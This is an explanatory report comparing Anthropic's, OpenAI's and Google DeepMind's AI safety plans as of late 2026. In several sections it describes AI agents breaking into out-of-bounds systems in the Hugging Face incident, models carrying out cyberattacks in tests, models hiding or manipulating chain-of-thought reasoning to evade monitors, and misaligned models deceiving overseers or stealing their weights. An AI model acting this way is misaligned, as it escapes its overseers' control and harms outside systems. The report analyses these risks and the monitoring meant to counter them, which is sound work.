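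*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's unredacted figures from the summer and calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. Outsiders cannot check the November decision in the same way, because some of the forecasts are confidential.

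Anthropic made the cautious choice by declaring the threshold met based on a forecast, since faster research shows up in benchmark results only after it has happened. The declaration brings in the measures in the bottom row and stricter rules on outside review, but it does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

#### Who decides

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes its models' dangerous abilities and the safeguards in place, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

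Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the company's case for continuing rests heavily on how little its models add to dangers that other companies' models already create, which is a sensible precaution. If a report covers models past the research threshold and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly unredacted version and comment publicly, though reviewers cannot block a decision.

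The reports sometimes contain bad news. In August 2026 Anthropic raised one risk rating, for AI models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

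Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on its progress. The goals are not binding, but the company met at least one of them almost three months early, in October 2026, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the system is meant to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for such flaws.

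One commitment does require a delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. But Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether such a commitment applies.

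### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he writes that trying to solve alignment with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

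Bostrom's advice to move quickly until AGI is available and slow down afterwards rests on similar reasoning. But extra time has uses besides alignment research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026, Amodei complains that Congress can take years to act while AI advances rapidly. A pause in 2023 might have given lawmakers a head start. He answers that nobody knew then what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws would probably have missed the worst of them. He says Anthropic made this mistake with its own voluntary rules, where requirements of little importance could take up 95% of the effort.

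Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, and he admits that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents like the one in that incident could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

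He proposed three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives independent assessors ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
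- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports in the meantime.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay turns parts of this plan into an outline for US legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. The most unusual proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI for years to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently, but he thinks no company should let a model build its successor, which then builds the next, without any human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he suggests a waiting period in which developers may not use a significantly more capable model to improve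 future ones.

Anthropic has already taken some steps alone, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists. They line up with the five principles like this:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra updates for some models |
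| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases, training and internal use | Sends some risk reports to outside reviewers, who have no power to block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like that of employees at every frontier company | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially | Waits 14 days, but allows safety and security work during that time |
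| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models |

The six-week delay moves the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. The pause in releases will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. It applies to customers but not to internal use, which is where OpenAI's failure that summer took place.

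In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. They still suggest that the waiting period matters much more than the six-week training delay, which made the headlines.

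Lifland supports most of the principles but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei thinks companies can make AI safe while they keep building it at a slower pace.

### Coxon: pressure wears down good intentions

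Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September challenges the idea that a company can remain careful while it races. Coxon worked on pretraining and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers see the dangers but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

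Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it might in the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

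Coxon's testimony is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, but his argument about incentives does not depend on any misconduct. Hubinger replied publicly that Anthropic is "trying its best", which doesn't answer Coxon's argument that people can try their best and still give way to competition. Amodei's essay, published four days after the resignation, comes closer to answering it. He accepts that commercial incentives can make the risks worse and asks for limits that would bind every company.

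### Mowshowitz: the top is too low

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic can get rivals to copy it, but considers even its best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards something extremely dangerous, and the safeguards it gets them to adopt will not be enough. He also argues that Amodei doesn't adequately support his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks careful work solves most problems with today's systems but may not be enough for much more capable ones.

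Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence supports this objection. Rivals can copy a filter against weapons research or a schedule for risk reports, but not a solution that nobody has found. Amodei would presumably reply that slowing down gives researchers time to find one, and that current models are useful for the search. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the slowdown lasting long enough.

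Mowshowitz adds that a company can also drive a race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he says the effect is weaker. This leaves Anthropic with less reason to be first, since it could give up some of its lead and still set an example. The delays announced in November are a small move in that direction.

### Karpf: a company should not set its own pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to Amodei's role more than to his ideas. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

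Karpf criticizes the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but evaluators who depend on a company's permission lack those supervisors' legal authority. Karpf expects evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them to end up applying for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

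Anthropic went public two months after Karpf wrote this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes the offering as the largest on record, raising $81 billion. Anthropic now has many more shareholders who could lose money if it slows down. They did not seem worried at first, since the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay, but one morning's trading is little evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

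Karpf is less convincing when he claims that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked for a government power to block dangerous models, based on the regulation of aircraft, and the September essay calls on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. In November he added that states should be free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm they cause. A company that wanted only friendly rules would be unlikely to ask for these measures, even if the testing requirements resemble what Anthropic already does.

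None of this is law yet. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States but could advance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Until it passes, Karpf's objection holds for the steps Anthropic has taken alone, which Amodei calls experiments and which the company can end when it likes.

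## OpenAI: build in steps, with safety thresholds and limits on superintelligence

OpenAI puts less weight than Anthropic on influencing its rivals and more on learning from the systems it builds and releases, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model that is only somewhat more capable than the last, watches how people use it and what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next.

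The argument depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems that could solve only toy problems gave way to systems that could change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the model before AGI should have many of the same faults in a milder form, and people can find them by using it.

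In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced in hindsight but led OpenAI to iterative deployment. He also thinks releases help everyone outside the company, because society needs time to understand and adapt to each new level of ability. For instance, when models become good at finding security flaws, people can use them to repair open-source software and critical infrastructure. If a developer worked in secret until it had AGI, nobody outside the company could use its earlier models to adapt or make such repairs.

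OpenAI described a small example of this kind of learning in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Some staff had been using a model trained to work for long periods on hard problems, and its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. It failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions instead of single steps.

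### Where the argument can break

A sudden jump in capability would weaken the argument most directly, since lessons from one model may not apply to a much stronger one. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that insights from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Even without a sudden jump, developers would have less time to learn from each model if each one helped build the next and the gaps between them shrank.

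Harm can also occur before release. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so customer feedback would not have revealed the problem.

Learning from mistakes also works only if people notice the mistakes and survive them. If a model behaved well while it was weak and badly once it was strong enough to get away with it, its early behavior would reassure developers until it was too late to correct the problem.

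OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies they produce. These precautions are sensible, but OpenAI would lose much of what it hopes to learn from wide use, and the most dangerous systems would remain inside the company.

### An automated AI researcher

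OpenAI expects human researchers to need AI's help to solve alignment. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published a plan, *Built for broad benefit*, which calls for powerful systems to stay safe, aligned and under human control. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes their forecast that by March 2028 AI may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside the company's researchers. Altman and Pachocki rejected full automation as unfulfilling and dangerous, and said people should keep deciding what is worth doing. They also wanted an international body that could slow AI development.

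Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on September 6, made the automated researcher part of OpenAI's most urgent goal. The plan has four parts:

1. Build an AI system that can carry out AI research.
2. Work with it on alignment and on better ways to monitor models.
3. Use the results to build up evidence that the next, more capable system is safe.
4. Find ways for people to remain part of the process, and slow down when the evidence is too weak.

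Pachocki thinks the field is heading toward self-improving AI anyway, and that a company must work on it to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the timing was awkward, because OpenAI published another post on the same day, about speeding up its research, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

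The two positions are compatible if OpenAI would slow down as part of an agreement but not alone. Pachocki does promise that the company will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", and it has paused some training. But as long as OpenAI decides what is needed, outsiders will find it hard to tell this plan from an ordinary race.

### Why good behavior in training is not enough

Pachocki distinguishes two meanings of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do what people ask of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or contradictory, when the situation is unfamiliar, or when it believes nobody is watching. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. Developers have two main ways to work on it.

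One is to reward good behavior during training. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written set of principles and rewards the ones that fit. Pachocki says this can work very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered and how the model applies the lessons to new ones. He gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The agents respected one boundary, in that they did not try to manipulate people into helping them, but they ignored the spirit of their other training and broke into systems that were plainly out of bounds.

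The other method relies on values the model has already learned from human writing. Developers can train it on more texts that encourage good conduct, or steer it toward a well-behaved character like those in its training data. But if they then train it intensively to achieve difficult goals, it can learn to twist decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever works. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

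OpenAI combines these methods, and Pachocki reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But more capable models will probably face more unfamiliar situations and more training on hard goals, the conditions under which these methods fail. Pachocki warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of general intelligence.

There is also no good theory that predicts how a model will apply its training to new situations, so developers have to check how it behaves. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the model's chain of thought. The company rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely on this less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, some of which the company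 has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hopes to supplement the method with monitors that read the network's internal activity directly.

He therefore concludes that no lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed "for much longer", though he gives no date. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are widely mandated safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

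Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defense, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop hostile agents. This is a strong reason to use the best current models to repair software, but a weaker reason to hurry toward much smarter ones, because a lab that does so may also lead to attackers having similar models sooner.

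### Can AI be trusted to align AI?

The plan looks circular because it would use a system that nobody fully understands to help make such systems understandable. If the automated researcher is misaligned, it could quietly misdirect the work. Even an aligned one could make a convincing mistake that people can't spot.

Pachocki himself has remarked that current training methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. It is usually easy to measure whether a model scores higher, but hard to measure whether it is trustworthy in situations nobody has tested. An automated researcher may therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment, even if its users would prefer the reverse.

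Mowshowitz (2026), in a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*, adds that an automated alignment researcher and an AI that improves itself look like nearly the same technology. Pachocki had written that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gave priority to self-improvement and automated alignment work. Mowshowitz would prefer that OpenAI prioritize mathematics research or, better still, medical research.

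The best reply is that people don't have to trust the researcher if they can check its work. OpenAI has found that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. People can also rerun its experiments and test a new monitor on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. They can start with a system weak enough to supervise and use it to prepare for a slightly stronger one. Pachocki adds that alignment has so far progressed along with AI generally. Training from human feedback was key to the first AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models could reason in writing. He doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize.

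This reply works well for results that people can test, but less well for predictions about how a much smarter system will behave when nobody can stop it, since nobody can safely test those first. OpenAI acknowledges that using intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". The plan also has a timing problem, because monitoring has to stay reliable until the automated researcher is good enough to improve on it, and Pachocki says monitoring is already getting worse. Hobbhahn's minimal plan relies on monitoring in the same way.

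Keeping people involved may be difficult even if the AI is trustworthy. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz predicts that companies will remove people from the loop once those people stop contributing, because rivals that do so will move faster. Altman and Pachocki would leave people in charge of direction and judgment. This could slow a company down, so it is much easier to maintain if every developer accepts the same limit.

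### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's own rules for when to add safeguards are in its Preparedness Framework. The version it published in April 2025 tracks three areas of danger and has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In simplified form, the levels are:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
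| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

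The last row seems to conflict with the rest of OpenAI's strategy. The company's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, and a sufficiently good one would reach the level that OpenAI classifies as most dangerous in its own framework.

Astra was the first model to reach Critical in any area. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the designation, for cybersecurity, on September 1 after several weeks of tests. The company released the model two days later, and *Safety overview* (2026) described how it had strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity. So a Critical rating prevents a model's release only until OpenAI judges its own safeguards sufficient.

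OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company handles the risks covered by California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to released models, but only in some cases to models used inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The Hugging Face incident showed why such cases matter. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

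### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, OpenAI proposed stricter conditions for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

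Unlike a list of test results, a safety case has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. For example, to show that agents in training cannot harm anyone outside, a company might claim that the agents cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would detect an attempt, and that staff would stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

All three claims would have been false for the exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack. A written argument would not have guaranteed a better decision, but someone would have had to explain why the earlier message-board activity did not undermine that argument. The proposal also leaves a gap because it covers training runs, whereas the attack began in a test of existing abilities.

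The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify these practices. It doubts that safety cases can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that engineers did not design. That is honest, but it leaves the hard question of what to do when the best available safety case is not good enough, which in aviation would keep the aircraft on the ground.

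### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The quality of written safety arguments depends on the people who write and challenge them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

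The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sharing information while doing legitimate safety work. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. That would be a serious problem for a company that wants outside auditors to enforce safety standards, because auditors depend on staff to tell them what is going wrong.

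### Limits on superintelligence

At the end of November, OpenAI added something that iterative deployment had lacked, a limit on how far the steps should go. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30:

- There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.
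- Developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

The limits are meant to apply even if alignment succeeds because, as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), an AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is. This goes further than much of OpenAI's earlier writing, in which the main task was to make each system safe. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

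The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The effect of the second condition depends on whether "people" includes those working with AI assistants. If it does, every improvement in the assistants raises the limit; if it doesn't, the limit would hardly move.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a good place to start, because many other safeguards depend on monitoring. If people cannot tell what a model is trying to do, they will also struggle to judge whether its alignment training worked or whether its research can be trusted. Pachocki says people's ability to monitor models is already weakening, so a strict version of the threshold might apply soon.

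OpenAI wants developers to share the same rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But to share a limit, developers need a way to compare their models.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and, before each new piece, assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that did come next, and lower is better. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* gives the formula for a text of N pieces:

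Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln P(each piece, given the pieces before it))

Suppose a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before reading each one. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

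Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss, instead. The loss is 2 bits for the weaker model and 1 bit for the better one. Pachocki treats the two measures as equivalent, since either can be calculated from the other.

This affects how to read the figures OpenAI first published with the essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, so these scores cannot be perplexities in the textbook sense and are probably losses. Even a small difference in loss adds up over a long text. If the figures are in bits, the newer models would assign a correct passage of 100 pieces about half a million times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

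Pachocki favors this measure because he thinks developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict an enormous amount of data. A prediction score therefore tracks the source of many abilities at once. As the scores fell, OpenAI's models first learned to converse fluently, later reached expert level in cybersecurity, and most recently produced results on open mathematical problems. Publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

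Monitoring is getting harder partly because better-pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, as Pachocki wrote in September. Limiting how low a model's perplexity can go might also slow that trend.

However, using this measure as the basis for an agreement would take a lot of care. According to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, scores depend heavily on a model's vocabulary, the pieces into which it divides text, so a developer can lower a model's perplexity just by changing its vocabulary. Measuring the loss per byte of text would largely solve this, but everyone would also have to use the same test texts and keep them out of training, because a model that had memorized them would look more capable than it is.

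Prediction scores also miss much of what developers do after pretraining. For example, two models with the same score could differ greatly in persistence, which developers can train for separately. Pachocki allows for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but he doesn't say how to combine them. Developers also can't tell from a score which new abilities the next drop in perplexity will bring.

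He also doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. A week later, Altman and Brockman still gave no figure. Constantin points out that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) describes the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

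That is a little harsh, since OpenAI has published its scores and said what the first threshold should depend on. But the limit has no number, so no company can break it, and the proposal does not yet specify what happens when a condition fails. Amodei's proposed waiting period for self-improvement, announced the same day, is at least specific enough to check.

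## Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, set out its technical plan in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), who belong to the company's AGI safety team, call the paper the best place to read the team's overall vision.

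### What DeepMind assumes about progress

The plan rests on five assumptions:

- **Current methods continue.** Developers will reach AGI with large neural networks like today's, so safeguards should fit into present ways of training them.
- **AI won't stop at human level.** People will find it harder to supervise AI as it pulls ahead of them, so AI has to help with the supervision.
- **Powerful AI could arrive by 2030.** DeepMind therefore prefers safeguards it can put in place quickly to ones with stronger theoretical guarantees that may come too late.
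- **Progress may feed on itself.** If AI automates research, people may have very little time to notice new problems and react.
- **Capabilities won't make large sudden jumps.** They should grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort.

The last assumption matters most because it allows DeepMind to test its methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without needing a method that would work on arbitrarily capable AI. But DeepMind does not claim that progress will be smooth over calendar time. If AI sped up research, DeepMind, like OpenAI, would have less time to learn from each model. It says AI might then take over more of the safety work. Unlike OpenAI, it sees automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, not as the main goal.

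Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team, usually plans between three months and five years ahead. In an interview posted as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he rejects the idea that a developer must know how to align superintelligence or else do nothing, and says there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, notes that most people who work on AI safety disagree. If Shah is right, finding and fixing problems a few years ahead is sensible. Someone who expects misalignment by default would want a solution before anyone builds the system, but DeepMind's paper explicitly leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

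### Four kinds of risk

DeepMind sorts risks by their cause, because each cause needs a different remedy.

*Misuse* means a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example to attack a power station's computers. *Misalignment* means the AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. For example, it might give human checkers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. A *mistake* is harm that the AI did not foresee, such as burning out a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. *Structural risks* come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

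One event can belong to several groups. For instance, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. The attack on Hugging Face was mainly misalignment in DeepMind's sense, because many of the agents noted that their actions were out of bounds.

The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. DeepMind thinks ordinary safety engineering can handle mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms and institutions that a developer cannot create by itself. Excluding structural risks is a large omission, because they include a race that pushes every company to cut corners. DeepMind's technical plan therefore doesn't address Amodei's and Coxon's main worry about competition. DeepMind acknowledges this and calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

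To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If it could, the company adds safeguards and then tries to break them. It gives its own testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may try much harder than they do. It also wants to use AI to fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. But DeepMind points out that attackers blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model.

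### Two lines of defense against misalignment

The first line of defense is to train a model that has the right goals. This requires people to tell good behavior from bad, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people judging them. DeepMind compares the problem to asking an ordinary person to rate a move by AlphaGo, its champion Go-playing program.

Its answer is *amplified oversight*, in which AI helps people judge AI. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other has a reason to expose it. Developers then train the model on these judgments. They also search for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly and add those to its training.

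A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent cannot find the one that contains the error. Shah and Farquhar describe a newer version in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater must then find a wrong estimate, which it cannot do because it has made its own argument too confusing. This is a theoretical result, and as of July 2026 the team had not published most of its experiments with debate.

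Help from AI can also backfire. The team studied people checking facts in AI answers and found that evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust the AI too much and become less accurate.

Another method, called MONA, is meant to remove the incentive to cheat even when nobody would notice the cheating. The developer rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of what it achieves later. The model therefore has no incentive to learn a trick that takes several steps to work. However, it can learn only those long plans whose value the overseer can recognize.

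DeepMind's second line of defense is designed for cases where the first has failed. The company treats the model like an untrusted employee, with restricted access, isolated workspaces and detailed logs. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one that takes more. The monitors are also AI and could be misaligned and fail to raise an alarm, so testers have a model try to cause harm and see whether the defenses stop it. DeepMind is wary of using a monitor's alarms to train the model, for the same reason that OpenAI tries not to punish what a model writes in its chain of thought.

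Having two lines of defense helps less if they tend to fail together, and they may, because a model that can fool its overseers during training is probably also good at fooling monitors afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of failing. Both would fail 1% of the time if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always happened together.

DeepMind describes four ways to argue that a model is safe:

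1. It is not capable of causing severe harm.
2. People would notice a harmful action and stop it.
3. Its training gave it no incentive to pursue other goals.
4. People understand its inner workings well enough to know that it will behave safely.

The company warned in 2025 that the first argument might soon stop working and that it was far from being able to make the fourth. The third is hard to prove because nobody can test every situation a model will meet. For now, the company relies mostly on the second.

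### How the plan has changed since 2025

Shah and Farquhar write that the field is now "fully in the midgame", and that their team focuses more on getting safeguards into Google's products. They used to avoid working on the current problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because those problems seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think the lessons from today's models will carry over to the models that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Amodei gives much the same reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023, but Shah and Farquhar use it to decide what to work on.

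Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had worked mainly on sparse autoencoders. These are meant to break a network's activity into parts that people can recognize. After mostly negative results on practical tasks, the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Its new work includes probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, which Google now uses to catch misuse of Gemini.

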